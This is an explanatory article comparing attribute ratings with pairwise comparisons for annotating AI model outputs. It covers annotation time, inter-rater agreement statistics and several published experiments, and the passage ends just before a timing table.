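# Attribute Ratings and Pairwise Comparisons: Annotation Cost and Inter-Rater Agreement

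## The two formats, and how cost and agreement are measured

Developers of AI language models depend on people, called annotators, to judge the text their models produce. An annotator reads a prompt and one or more responses to it, then records a label. The two most common label formats are attribute ratings and pairwise choices. In an attribute rating, the annotator scores one response on one named quality, such as correctness, usually on a five-point scale (a Likert scale). In a pairwise choice, the annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Some projects allow a tie, and some also record whether the chosen response is slightly better, better or much better (the preference strength).

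Annotators who rate responses need a steady sense of what a 3 or a 4 means. Choosing between two responses only requires comparing them, but the choice doesn't record whether both were good or both were poor. To find out which format gives more reliable information for the same money, researchers have to measure how long annotators take and how much they agree, and it is easy to measure either in a way that favours one format from the outset.

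### One prompt, labelled both ways

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, describe a public dataset that the chip company NVIDIA built from about 10,000 prompts with two responses each. Some 1,000 annotators in the United States, hired through the labelling company Scale AI, rated every response on five attributes from 0 to 4. One example in their guidelines has a short paragraph about a pop song as its prompt, followed by the question whether the paragraph contains any religious comments, "Yes or No?" Response 1 is the single word "No". Response 2 is "There are no religious comments in the paragraph." The guidelines give these ratings:

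| Attribute | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (overall quality) | 4 | 3 |
| Correctness and completeness | 4 | 4 |
| Coherence and clarity | 4 | 4 |
| Complexity of language | 0 | 1 |
| Verbosity | 0 | 2 |

Each score has a written anchor. A 4 on helpfulness means the response fits the spirit of the request completely, a 3 means it is mostly helpful but could be improved, and a 0 means it missed the point. Complexity and verbosity scores describe the response without judging its quality. A 4 on verbosity means the answer is long for what the user requested. Both responses are correct and clear, but the longer one scores one point lower on helpfulness, presumably because the user wanted one word.

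*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) released pairwise choices that annotators made right after rating the same material. Annotators picked one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or marked neither response as valid. The team left out a tie option so that annotators would look harder at small differences. "Slightly better" was for two responses that were equal in correctness and in following instructions. "Better" was for a clear winner over a response that was still appropriate, and "much better" was for cases such as a correct answer against a wrong one.

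Under these rules, annotators would prefer the one-word answer in the song example. An annotator who thinks the prompt required a literal yes or no would record "better", and one who sees only a few surplus words in the other answer would record "slightly better". In both cases the pair gets one label, with a direction and a strength, instead of the ten it got under attribute ratings.

Developers use both kinds of label chiefly to train reward models. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score, and the developer then uses that score to train the language model itself. Ratings suit a regression model, which learns to predict the annotators' score for each attribute. Choices suit a Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that one response beats another depends on the difference between their rewards. Training minimises

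−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss shrinks as the gap between the two rewards grows. Since only the gap matters, one could add a constant to the reward of every response to a given prompt and change nothing, so a Bradley–Terry reward has no fixed zero.

The other main use is evaluation. Kara and Işık (2026), in *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, had three neurosurgeons rate 90 chatbot answers to questions that patients ask after spinal surgery. The surgeons scored accuracy, clarity, completeness, relevance and patient safety on four-point scales, and Kara and Işık used the ratings to compare ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

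### Four units of cost

Studies of annotation report time per label, per response read, per pair or per usable training example, and often switch between these units without notice. Suppose, with invented figures, that an annotator needs a minute to read a response, five seconds to give one score and ten seconds to choose between two responses. Rating both responses on five attributes then takes 170 seconds, and choosing between them takes 130. The choice therefore takes about a quarter less time per pair, or 65 seconds per response read against 85 for the ratings. But it takes more time per label, because the 170 seconds of rating produce ten labels, at 17 seconds each, while the 130 seconds of choosing produce only one.

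These figures are all correct, but time per label almost automatically favours attribute ratings, and more so with each attribute a project adds. The extra labels may add little information. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between correctness and helpfulness scores was 0.94, so either score closely predicts the other.

Real timings can mislead in the same way. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had art experts rate and compare Chinese paintings on five aesthetic dimensions. Experts' median times ranged from 12 to 46 seconds per painting for rating and from 21 to 28 seconds per pair for comparison. Because each pair contains two paintings, comparison took only about 10 to 14 seconds per painting viewed, which makes it look faster than rating. But to cover a set of 50 paintings, each expert rated 50 paintings and compared 612 pairs. The time for a full ranking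 must include all 612 comparisons, or however many the design requires.

Time per usable training example also includes time spent on annotations that a project pays for and then discards. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues collected at least three annotations of each response and added two more where the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, which brought the average to 3.41 annotators. The vendor and the research team then excluded about half of all annotations, so each minute of annotation in the finished dataset represents roughly two minutes of paid work, not counting quality checks.

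The format also affects which annotations are usable. A regression model can learn from two responses that both scored 3, but a Bradley–Terry model can use a pair only if one response was preferred. When preparing the preference data, Wang and colleagues removed about 10% of the pairs because the annotators' choices were too far apart, and a further 22% because the choices averaged out to no preference. They kept 7,118 pairs, compared with 10,681 in the released ratings. The pairs removed for lack of a preference are mostly those whose responses are nearly equal in quality, so the cost of a usable choice rises as the responses become more alike.

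### Agreement beyond chance

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It is easy to understand and easy to inflate, since two people who label at random will match some of the time. Cohen's kappa takes out the matches that one would expect by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned labels at random in their own usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative when annotators agree less often than expected by chance.

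For example, two annotators might each choose between response A and response B in 100 pairs, agree on 70 of them, and each pick A half the time. By chance, they would both pick A in 25% of pairs and both pick B in another 25%, so pₑ is 0.50. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

Suppose two annotators rate 100 strong responses, and we look only at whether each response gets the top score. Each annotator gives the top score to 90 responses, and they agree on 84, more than the 70 in the earlier example. Two people who each give the top score 90% of the time would, by chance, both give it 81% of the time and both withhold it 1% of the time, so pₑ is 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. It is low because, although both annotators gave the top score to 82 responses, each withheld it from ten, and only two of those ten were the same.

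When one label is rare, agreement can be high and kappa low, which Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) call the kappa paradox in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a checklist to 20 extracts from medical records, and on one item they reached 97% agreement with a kappa of 0.027. On five other items they agreed every time, but kappa could not be calculated because the ratings did not vary.

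The low figure, 0.11, is the better guide for telling the best responses from the merely good ones, because the annotators barely agree on which responses fall short. It can mislead someone who only wants to know whether a typical response is acceptable, since the 84% is reassuring on that point.

Kappa depends on the mix of labels, so Geijer and colleagues warn against comparing its values across studies except in broad terms. Kappa values are often called "moderate" or "substantial" according to cut-offs that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, based on their own opinion.

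### Ordered scores and larger panels

Plain kappa treats a 3 against a 4 as being as large a disagreement as a 0 against a 4. This wastes information when scores are on an ordered scale, so other statistics use the distances between scores or their order. The statistics can give very different results for the same annotators. Suppose two annotators rate four responses on a scale from 0 to 4. One gives 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the other, who is more lenient, gives 1, 2, 3 and 4.

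| Statistic | What it measures | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Share of identical scores | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | Identical scores beyond chance, for two annotators | −0.23 |
| Fleiss' kappa | The same idea for larger panels, with chance agreement taken from the pooled scores | −0.28 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | Agreement beyond chance, with each disagreement weighted by the square of its size | 0.71 |
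| Krippendorff's alpha | One minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement (here with squared distances) | 0.71 |
| Intraclass correlation | Share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses | 0.77 or 1.00 |
| Kendall's W | Agreement between whole rankings, from 0 to 1 | 1.00 |

The annotators never give the same score, but they rank the responses identically. Their scores differ entirely because of scale use, meaning how lenient an annotator is and how often they give extreme scores.

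Wang and colleagues used quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa for HelpSteer2 because it penalizes large disagreements more heavily, counting a gap of one point as 1 and a gap of four points as 16. They preferred it to Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha because, with 1,000 annotators, the same people seldom labelled the same set of items. Fleiss' kappa does require the same number of annotators for every item, and HelpSteer2 had between three and five. The argument is weaker against alpha, which works for any number of annotators and tolerates missing labels.

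Weighting kappa does not remove the effect of bunched scores. In HelpSteer2, coherence scores averaged 3.64 out of 4. In the first round of annotation, coherence had a weighted kappa of 0.169, the lowest of the five attributes, while helpfulness had 0.465. Bunching near the top of the scale probably explains part of the gap. Vague guidelines may also explain some of it, since the team later had to clarify whether coherence covered earlier turns of a conversation.

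The table gives two values for the intraclass correlation because it comes in several versions, and Geijer and colleagues advise researchers always to report which one they used. The absolute-agreement version counts a constant offset between annotators as error and gives 0.77, while the consistency version ignores the offset and gives 1.00. Versions also differ in whether they measure the reliability of one annotator or of a panel's average. *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots' Responses* reports both for three evaluators who scored 132 chatbot answers to dental questions.

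Kendall's W requires a complete ranking from every annotator, which pairwise choices do not directly provide. Zhao and colleagues therefore ran each expert's comparisons through Elo, the system that rates chess players from their game results, and ranked the paintings by their Elo ratings. On average, a painting appeared in about 24 of an expert's comparisons, while its place in the same expert's rating order came from one score per dimension. Because W measures agreement between finished rankings, and many choices contribute to each position in a pairwise ranking, W can be high even when individual choices are unreliable.

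### A common set of labels

It makes little sense to rank a five-point rating against a two-way choice by kappa, because the rating labels a single response and the choice labels a pair. Chance agreement also differs with the number of options. Annotators who pick labels evenly at random agree 20% of the time with five options, 33% with three and 50% with two.

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but the number of options still affects it. If annotators pick the right label 85% of the time and spread their mistakes evenly over the others, with all labels equally common, their kappa is 0.49 with two options, 0.60 with three and 0.66 with five. On a real five-point scale, accuracy would also fall, which lowers kappa, because annotators confuse a 3 with a 4 more easily than a win with a loss. Nobody can say in advance which effect will be larger.

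The remedy is to convert the ratings into choices. For each pair, one compares the two scores that the same annotator gave on the same attribute. The higher-scoring response is preferred, and equal scores make a tie. This is called an induced preference. In the song example, the helpfulness scores of 4 and 3 induce a preference for the one-word answer, and the correctness scores induce a tie. Verbosity scores can't be used this way because a higher score does not mean a better response. One then computes the same statistic, over the same pairs, for the induced preferences and for the choices that annotators made directly. Zhao and colleagues used this as their strict comparison for the paintings and treated agreement on the original labels as background.

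The conversion also removes the effect of leniency if the same annotator scored both responses in a pair. In the table above, the strict and lenient annotators' scores give the same winner in all six possible pairs. If different annotators had scored the two responses, the difference in their leniency would appear as a false preference.

Comparing the two formats requires a rule for ties. Five-point ratings often give two items the same score, but pairwise comparisons have no ties if annotators were forced to choose. Dropping the tied pairs removes many of the hardest ones, which makes the ratings look better than they are. Keeping ties as a third label avoids this problem, but only if annotators could also declare a tie when they compared items directly.

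Annotators may prefer one of two responses even when they give both the same score. Wang and colleagues found a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores. In early experiments, they also found that choices derived from ratings made lacklustre training data for Bradley–Terry models. Induced preferences reflect the coarseness of the five-point scale as well as the annotators' judgments, but they are still a fair test of ratings used to rank responses because the scale is part of the format.

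### Averages over a panel

Projects seldom rely on one annotator, so the reliability of an average often matters more than that of a single label. Reliability here means how closely one panel's averages would match those of another panel drawn from the same annotators. If ρ is the reliability of one annotator, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k annotators:

ρₖ = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

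With ρ at 0.40, the mean rating of three annotators has a reliability of 1.2 / 1.8, or 0.67, and the mean of five has a reliability of 0.77. The surgeons' ratings in the study by Kara and Işık fit the formula closely. For accuracy, the intraclass correlation was 0.250 for one surgeon and 0.500 for the mean of three. For overall quality, it was 0.524 for one surgeon and 0.768 for the mean of three.

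The formula can also be solved for the number of annotators needed to reach a target reliability. Reaching 0.80 would take twelve such surgeons for accuracy and four for quality. A format that takes twice as long per label can therefore cost less if its labels are reliable enough to need fewer than half as many annotators. The same calculation works for pairwise choices if one averages them, for instance into the share of annotators who preferred response A.

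The formula assumes that annotators are interchangeable and that their errors are independent. Adding annotators averages out one person's errors but does not correct a mistake that everyone makes.

### Agreement and validity

That limit applies to every statistic in this section. Agreement measures whether annotators give the same labels, while validity is whether those labels are right. Checking validity requires something outside the panel, such as a verified answer or a measured outcome. Kara and Işık had no external answer key for accuracy, because no single guideline covers the questions, and they list the reliance on expert judgment as a limitation. Even if the three surgeons had agreed perfectly, they could all have shared an outdated habit.

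Annotators can share habits because of the task as well as their training. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators favoured Response 2 in 41.6% of pairs and Response 1 in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether stronger models had happened to write more of the second responses or whether annotators favoured the response they read last. If annotators did have that bias, and saw the responses in the same order, it would have raised their agreement. A project that keeps only the annotations closest to one another will also report a higher kappa, whether or not the remaining labels are more accurate.

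Rules for close pairs can produce agreement too. The HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines instructed annotators to prefer the shorter response when two were otherwise tied. They also include an example question about what time it is in Singapore when it is 1pm in San Francisco. The two answers are 8pm and 10pm, and the correct label is that neither is valid, since it is 4am or 5am the next day, depending on daylight saving time. Without that option, annotators who found both answers wrong could apply the length rule and all pick 8pm because it is one character shorter.

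## Timed crowdsourcing experiments in both formats

A fair test of the two formats uses the same items for both, assigns people to a format at random, and converts the ratings into the pairwise preferences they imply before comparing errors. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven such tests on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. None of the tasks involved AI output. Two asked for subjective judgments of quality, and the other five had correct answers, so the team could count mistakes as well as disagreements.

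### Seven tasks in two versions

The team recruited 100 workers for each task and randomly assigned each one to the scoring or the comparing version. Workers who scored entered a number for every item, such as the age of a person in a photograph or the fraction of a box that a circle filled. Workers who compared saw items in pairs and picked the one with the higher value. The other tasks covered distances between American cities, spelling mistakes in paragraphs, the frequency of piano notes, the quality of advertising taglines, and the relevance of image search results for the query "Internet". Workers earned 20 cents per task in both versions.

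Shah and colleagues converted the scores into choices by comparing each worker's answers to consecutive questions. A wrong order counted as an error and a tie as half an error. Taglines and search results have no correct order, so for those two tasks "error" means the share of judgments on which workers disagreed.

*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) reports the same seven experiments with some figures changed. The table gives the 2014 figures, with an arrow to the 2015 figure where the two differ. Times are medians for the whole task.

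| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle areas | 6% | 18% → 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| City distances | 17% | 46% → 20% | 84 s | 305 s → 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% → 42% | 144 s → 316 s | 525 s |
| Piano notes | 20% | 31% → 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Taglines | 29% → 44% | 31% → 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
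| Search results | 22% → 31% | 27% → 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was faster than rating in all seven tasks in both papers, but the accuracy results changed more between the two. In 2014, comparing had the lower error in every task, with the largest gap for city distances. In 2015, that gap shrank from 29 points to three, and the result for taglines reversed, with slightly more disagreement among workers who compared. The discussion of the 2015 table doesn't mention these changes. The value of 144 seconds appears in both tables but in different cells, so a copying error in the first table may explain part of the difference.

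The tagline task is the most relevant to judging AI responses, because workers gave opinions on the originality, clarity and relevance of short texts. According to the later figures, pairwise comparisons took about a quarter less time than ratings on this task but did not improve agreement, which was poor in both formats. Workers making comparisons disagreed 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

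### Time per answer

Task times don't show how long each answer took, because the two versions required different numbers of answers. Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) reanalysed six of the seven experiments in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* and listed the number of judgments in each. For the taglines, they had 305 direct choices and 195 choices converted from scores. Ten taglines make five separate pairs, so dividing both counts by five gives 61 and 39 workers, which add up to the 100 who took part. The same calculation works for the other tasks, except that it gives 97 workers for the spelling task. Workers who compared items therefore gave half as many answers as workers who scored them.

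Dividing the 2015 task times by the number of answers gives the following. Instructions and loading times are included, so the figures are approximate.

| Task | Items | Time per choice | Time per score | Time saved per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages | 10 | 6 s | 7 s | 56% |
| Piano notes | 10 | 13 s | 13 s | 51% |
| Search results | 20 | 11 s | 9 s | 43% |
| City distances | 16 | 11 s | 9 s | 42% |
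| Spelling mistakes | 8 | 79 s | 66 s | 40% |
| Taglines | 10 | 50 s | 34 s | 27% |

Choosing between two items took about as long as scoring one, except for taglines, where it took 50% longer. Comparing was faster per item only because each choice covers two items. This saves time when a project has two responses to each prompt and the goal is to find the better one, since the alternative is to score both.

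The same timings favour scoring for ranking a larger set. A worker who scored ten taglines in 342 seconds implied an order for all 45 possible pairs, apart from ties, while one who compared them in 251 seconds ordered five pairs. When Shah and colleagues converted the scores to comparisons, they kept only five of the 45 pairs, which suits a test of accuracy per judgment but leaves most of the scoring workers' output unused.

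The time savings did not lower the cost of these experiments, because workers were paid a fixed amount per task. A worker on the tagline task earned about $2.10 an hour by scoring and $2.90 by comparing. A developer saves money only by paying less per task or by asking for more judgments in the same time.

The accuracy gains are less certain than the time savings. With 200 to 400 judgments per format in most tasks, chance alone could easily produce gaps as small as those for ages, distances and spelling in the 2015 table. The gaps for circles and piano notes are harder to explain by chance.

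### The argument that scores must contain more information

There is a simple argument that a developer should always collect scores. If someone gives one response a 7 and another a 5, we can tell which they prefer, but we can't recover the scores from the preference. The data-processing inequality in information theory is the general result that no operation on data can add information about the quantity behind it. By this argument, choices are a reduced version of scores, so no analysis of choices could beat the best analysis of scores.

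The inequality is correct, but the argument also assumes that a person's direct choice between two items matches the choice computed from the scores they give each item. Shah and colleagues tested this assumption by computing choices from workers' scores. If it held, the computed and direct choices would have about the same error rate. For circle areas, workers who compared directly were wrong 6% of the time, while the choices computed from scores were wrong 17% or 18% of the time. Shah and colleagues' explanation was that people do not compare two items by scoring each one and then checking which score is higher.

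That explanation fits the piano notes well, because few people can put a frequency on a note but many can hear which of two notes is higher. Some workers may also have judged the circles precisely and then rounded their answers to the nearest 5% or 10%. Rounding would create ties, each counted as half an error, so those errors would come from reporting a number rather than from judging the circle. The practical result is the same, because a developer receives only the reported number. However, a finer scale would help workers who round their answers but not those who can't produce a number at all.

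Rastogi and colleagues tested whether direct choices and choices converted from scores are equivalent. For each pair of items, they compared how often the first item won in each format, then combined the differences into one statistic. They repeatedly shuffled the judgments between the two groups and recalculated the statistic to see how large it would be by chance. Across all six tasks, with 2,017 direct choices and 1,671 converted ones, a difference at least as large as the observed one would be rare if the formats were equivalent (p = 0.003).

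The result for single tasks is much weaker, with a clear difference only for ages (p = 0.001). The p-values were 0.08 for taglines, 0.19 for search results, and above 0.5 for piano notes, distances and spelling. Rastogi and colleagues suggested that the formats differ more on subjective tasks, and they counted ages among these even though a photographed person has a true age. The samples for single tasks were smaller, so the test could have missed real differences. The circles, which had the clearest gap in accuracy, were not among the six tasks. A low p-value is also only evidence that the formats differ, not that a particular one was more accurate.

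### How low the noise must be

A direct choice between two items may be more accurate than one derived from their scores, but scores also indicate how far apart the items are. Shah and colleagues weighed these advantages by comparing two models. Suppose there are d items, each with a true quality, and n answers spread evenly. In the scoring model, each answer is an item's true quality plus random noise with variance σ_c². In the comparison model, called the Thurstone model, random noise with variance σ_o² is added to the difference between two items' true qualities, and a person picks whichever item then seems better.

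Their Theorem 1 concerns the minimax error, the average squared error of the best possible method of estimation in the worst case it could face. For scoring, the error per item is

σ_c² × d/n

This follows from ordinary averaging. Each item gets n/d scores, and averaging that many scores divides the variance by n/d. For comparing, Shah and colleagues proved that the error per item lies between two limits:

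0.0008κ × σ_o² × d/n  and  (5/κ²) × σ_o² × d/n

Here κ depends on how widely the items differ in quality relative to the noise, σ_o. If B is the largest distance of any item's quality from the average, κ = Φ(2B/σ_o) × (1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. κ is at most 0.25 and falls towards zero as the differences grow. When nearly everyone picks the same item, the choices show which item is better but little about how much better.

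Both errors grow in proportion to the number of items and shrink in proportion to the number of answers. The better format therefore depends on the noise in each kind of answer and on how far apart the items are, not on the size of the project. Pairwise comparison is better when its noise is low enough.

The theorem's limits are too far apart to give a usable value for "low enough". With κ at 0.25, the upper limit is 80σ_o² × d/n and the lower one is 0.0002σ_o² × d/n. Comparing is certain to be better only if its noise variance is less than one-eightieth of the variance for scoring, and scoring is certain to be better only if the noise variance for comparing is more than 5,000 times the variance for scoring. Real projects would almost certainly fall between these values. The 2015 paper proved the same dependence on d and n for a wider family of comparison models and left the exact threshold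 to future work.

Shah and colleagues advised developers to collect a few answers in each format on items with known values to measure the noise directly. This is feasible for factual questions with verified answers but harder for judgments of helpfulness or style.

They also checked how well each format recovers the true values when several people contribute. They drew five workers at random from each format, estimated every item's value from their answers, and repeated this 100 times. This time they used the numerical scores without converting them. The rank correlation in the table is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

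| Task | Squared error, comparing | Squared error, scoring | Rank correlation, comparing | Rank correlation, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |

Pairwise comparisons produced a better order than ratings in all three tasks, although the five workers who compared items gave half as many answers as those who rated them and took less time. Comparisons also had lower squared error for distances, while the two formats had similar squared error for spelling.

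The distance result looks doubtful given the later figures. If scores put 46% of pairs in the wrong order, as the 2014 table reported, the rank correlation should be about 0.08, almost exactly the 0.085 in this table. The 2015 paper lowered the error to 20%, which would imply a correlation of about 0.6, but kept the correlation at 0.085. Both figures could be right, since the error rates cover only consecutive items and the correlation covers all of them, but they are hard to reconcile. The piano notes are stronger evidence in favor of pairwise comparisons.

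In the same paper, Shah and colleagues showed that the choice of pairs affects how many comparisons an accurate ranking needs. If people compare each item only with its neighbours in a chain, the worst-case error is larger than with all possible pairs, by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the number of items. Comparing each item with a few others, well mixed across the set, works about as well as comparing every pair. In three further Mechanical Turk experiments with 140 workers each, comparing all pairs generally gave the lowest error and the chain the highest. In any design, some path of comparisons must link every item to every other. If responses are compared only with others to the same prompt, no path links different prompts, so choices alone can't show whether the best answer to one prompt is as good as the best answer to another.

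### Paintings and image captions

Two 2026 studies by overlapping teams at the Rochester Institute of Technology timed both formats on material closer to what annotators of AI output see. Both studies are much smaller than the Mechanical Turk experiments.

In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments*, Bethi, Jhade and colleagues (2026) had seven people rate ten paintings from 1 to 10 for beauty and for liking, and make ten pairwise comparisons. They excluded the two who gave constant answers, leaving five. Ratings took 27.3 seconds per painting on average, and comparisons took 10.7 seconds per pair, about 60% less. The reported times for beauty and liking are identical within each format, so each time probably covers both judgments.

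On these figures, comparing two paintings took less time than rating one, a far larger advantage than in any of the Mechanical Turk tasks. Averaged over all pairs of participants and all four conditions, the published figures come to 72% agreement for preferences induced from ratings but only 52% for direct choices, where chance agreement would be 50%. For representational paintings, where comparing saved the most time (it took 7.5 seconds, and rating took 29.2), direct choices agreed only 44% of the time. The low agreement may mean that participants chose hastily.

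Part of the agreement gap comes from the analysis. Bethi and colleagues left out pairs with equal ratings, which tends to make agreement look higher for ratings. With five comparisons per person in each condition, one changed answer moves the agreement between two participants by 20 percentage points. The finding that half as many people disengaged when comparing is based on one person out of seven when comparing and two when rating.

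Bethi and colleagues also estimated the time a larger project would take. For 1,000 paintings, five ratings each would take about 38 hours, and five comparisons per painting would take about 15. However, five comparisons may not be an adequate substitute for five ratings. When they trained models on each kind of label, the comparison model needed around ten comparisons per painting to come within 5 to 10% of the rating model on representational paintings. Collecting that many would take about 30 hours, only about a fifth less time than the ratings. They derived the training comparisons from existing ratings, so the result doesn't reflect the disagreement they found among people who compared paintings directly.

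In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how well captions describe images. Eight people rated captions and also compared pairs of them, some for two different images and others for the same image. On average, comparisons were faster than ratings and had higher agreement.

The experiments may have found opposite results on agreement because they used different material. Anyone can check a caption against its image, whereas two people may prefer different paintings without either being mistaken. If so, the caption results would be the better guide to judgments of correctness, and the painting results to judgments of style. But samples of eight and five people are too small to establish this, or to show how much time pairwise comparison would save in a large project.

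Two captions for one image resemble two responses to one prompt. An annotator comparing the captions looks at the image once, but would have to look at it twice to rate them at separate times. Some of the advantage of a comparison may therefore come from showing the items together. A project that shows both responses side by side and asks for a rating of each would get that benefit too.

### When comparing is faster

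A simple model of annotation time explains most of these results. Let r be the time to take in one item, s the time to decide on its score, and c the time to choose between two items. Scoring both items in a pair takes 2r + 2s, and comparing them takes 2r + c. Comparing therefore saves 2s − c regardless of r, so the percentage saved is largest when items are quick to take in and scores are hard to decide on.

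The photographs meet both conditions. Workers can see a face in a moment but need longer to estimate its age, and comparing saved about 8 of the 14 seconds needed to score a pair. For taglines, comparing saved about 18 of the 68 seconds needed to score a pair, which took longer because workers had to read and think about the texts. If responses take minutes to read, the same number of seconds would be a small percentage of the total.

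Giving a five-point attribute rating with written anchors is also easier than estimating a frequency or a distance. Unless annotators have to rate several attributes, s is therefore likely to be smaller than it was for piano notes, and comparisons would save less time.

The spelling task does not fit this account because the format changed how people read. Workers had to count every mistake in a paragraph to score it, but only had to notice which paragraph had more mistakes to compare two. Comparing saved them about 52 seconds per pair, probably because they did not count to the end, and their error rate was no worse (40% against 42%), although both rates were close to guessing. An annotator who checks two responses for factual errors can take a similar shortcut by stopping at the first serious mistake in one of them. The annotator may well make the right choice, but will miss any errors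 further down.

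## Experts who rated and compared the same paintings

In the Mechanical Turk experiments, separate groups of workers did the scoring and the comparing. Zhao and colleagues had the same experts judge the same paintings in both formats, so any difference in the results can't come from different people or different material. Their dataset, PPAINT, contains 150 Chinese paintings, with 50 each of flowers and birds, landscapes, and figures. Five specialists from fine-arts academies judged each category, for a total of 15 experts.

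Experts rated one painting at a time, giving it a whole number from 1 to 5 for each of five attributes: brush technique, coloration, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. They also compared two paintings from the same category side by side, choosing A, B or a tie on each attribute. The 50 paintings in a category make 1,225 possible pairs, and all five of the category's experts compared the same 612. The experts gave 3,750 scores and made 45,900 choices across all categories.

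Taste matters more with paintings than in most judgments of AI responses, but the experts also had a rubric that described all five score levels for each quality. For flower-and-bird paintings, the top level of coloration meant "highly personal color use", with two famous painters as examples.

### Ratings first, comparisons second

Before the ratings began, Zhao and colleagues showed each expert reference paintings for the score levels, to help them use the scale consistently. The references were not among the 150 paintings in the study, and experts could reopen them at any time. The software made experts look at a painting for at least 5 seconds before scoring it, and at a pair for at least 10 seconds.

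Every expert finished rating the paintings, rested for two days, and then compared them. If they had compared first, remembering which painting won could have influenced their scores. The rest gave them time to forget their exact scores, but not the paintings. They had already studied each painting and formed an opinion of it, which may have made their comparisons quicker and more consistent. Zhao and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out. Tiredness could have had the opposite effect, since comparing took each expert about seven hours and rating took about half an hour.

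Having half of the experts compare first would have shown how much the order mattered. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures that accompany speech, some participants rated first and others compared first. Those who rated first significantly preferred comparing, while those who compared first had no reliable preference. This is a reason to suspect that PPAINT's fixed order helped comparisons a little, although it concerns what people liked rather than how well they judged. Comparing was also faster in the gesture study (25 seconds versus 31) and had higher inter-rater reliability.

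### How far the experts agreed

Zhao and colleagues ranked the 50 paintings in each category twice for each expert, once from the expert's ratings and once from their pairwise choices. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among the experts' full rankings, averaged 0.795 for choices and 0.697 for ratings. It was higher for choices in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality.

W favours choices here, because each expert's ranking draws on far more choices than scores. Induced preferences on the same 612 pairs give a fairer comparison:

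| Agreement on the same pairs | Direct choices | Induced preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.373 | 0.306 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.373 | 0.309 |
| All five experts agree | 42.4% | 28.7% |
| At least four agree | 65.6% | 52.7% |

Experts still agreed more in their choices than in their scores, with a higher kappa in 12 of the 15 combinations. Ties probably explain part of the gap. Even an expert who spreads 50 paintings evenly over five scores gives equal scores to 225 of the 1,225 possible pairs, or 18%. When experts compared paintings directly, their tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%. The five-point scale therefore forced some experts into unwanted ties, and each of these counts as a disagreement with any colleague who scored the two paintings even one point apart. A finer scale might narrow the gap.

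To check consistency, Zhao and colleagues showed each expert 30 of the pairs a second time. Experts repeated their earlier judgment 78.3% to 93.3% of the time. The unanimity figures in the table imply that two different experts agreed less often, on between 63% and 70% of pairs, so the experts seem to have held different standards as well as made some careless choices. The experts also rated ten paintings twice, but the paper reports repeat agreement only for pairs, so it can't be compared between the two formats.

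Each expert's choices rarely contradicted one another. Depending on the expert, between 0.10% and 4.47% of triples were circular, meaning that the expert preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Choosing at random, without ties, would make 25% of triples circular.

The closest thing to a validity test compared the rankings with three quality tiers (high, medium and low) that experts had agreed on in discussion. For sets of three paintings, one from each tier, the rankings from pairwise comparisons matched the tier order 92% of the time and those from ratings 86%. Any bias the experts all shared would also have affected the tiers.

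### Habits with the scale, and with the pairs

The experts used the scale very differently, even though they had a rubric and reference paintings. The strictest expert's scores averaged 2.30 and the most lenient expert's 3.65. One expert gave a 1 or a 5 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time. The three panels rated different paintings, which may explain some of the variation, although each category had a similar mix of good, medium and poor work.

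Leniency doesn't affect the preferences induced from an expert's ratings, but heavy use of the extreme scores does. An expert who gives 81% extreme scores will tie at least a third of all possible pairs, however evenly they divide their scores. Rescaling can correct for strictness or leniency, but it can't break these ties because the expert recorded no difference between the paintings.

In the pairwise comparisons, all 15 experts chose painting A more often than painting B, in 52.8% to 70.0% of their judgments. Better paintings may have appeared more often as A. If the experts instead tended to choose A when they were unsure, that would have raised the share of unanimous pairs. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is less affected by such a tendency.

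### Seven hours of rating and 108 of comparing

The 15 experts spent about 7 hours in total on ratings and 108 on comparisons. The mean times below are these totals divided by the number of judgments. The medians are those Zhao and colleagues reported for individual experts.
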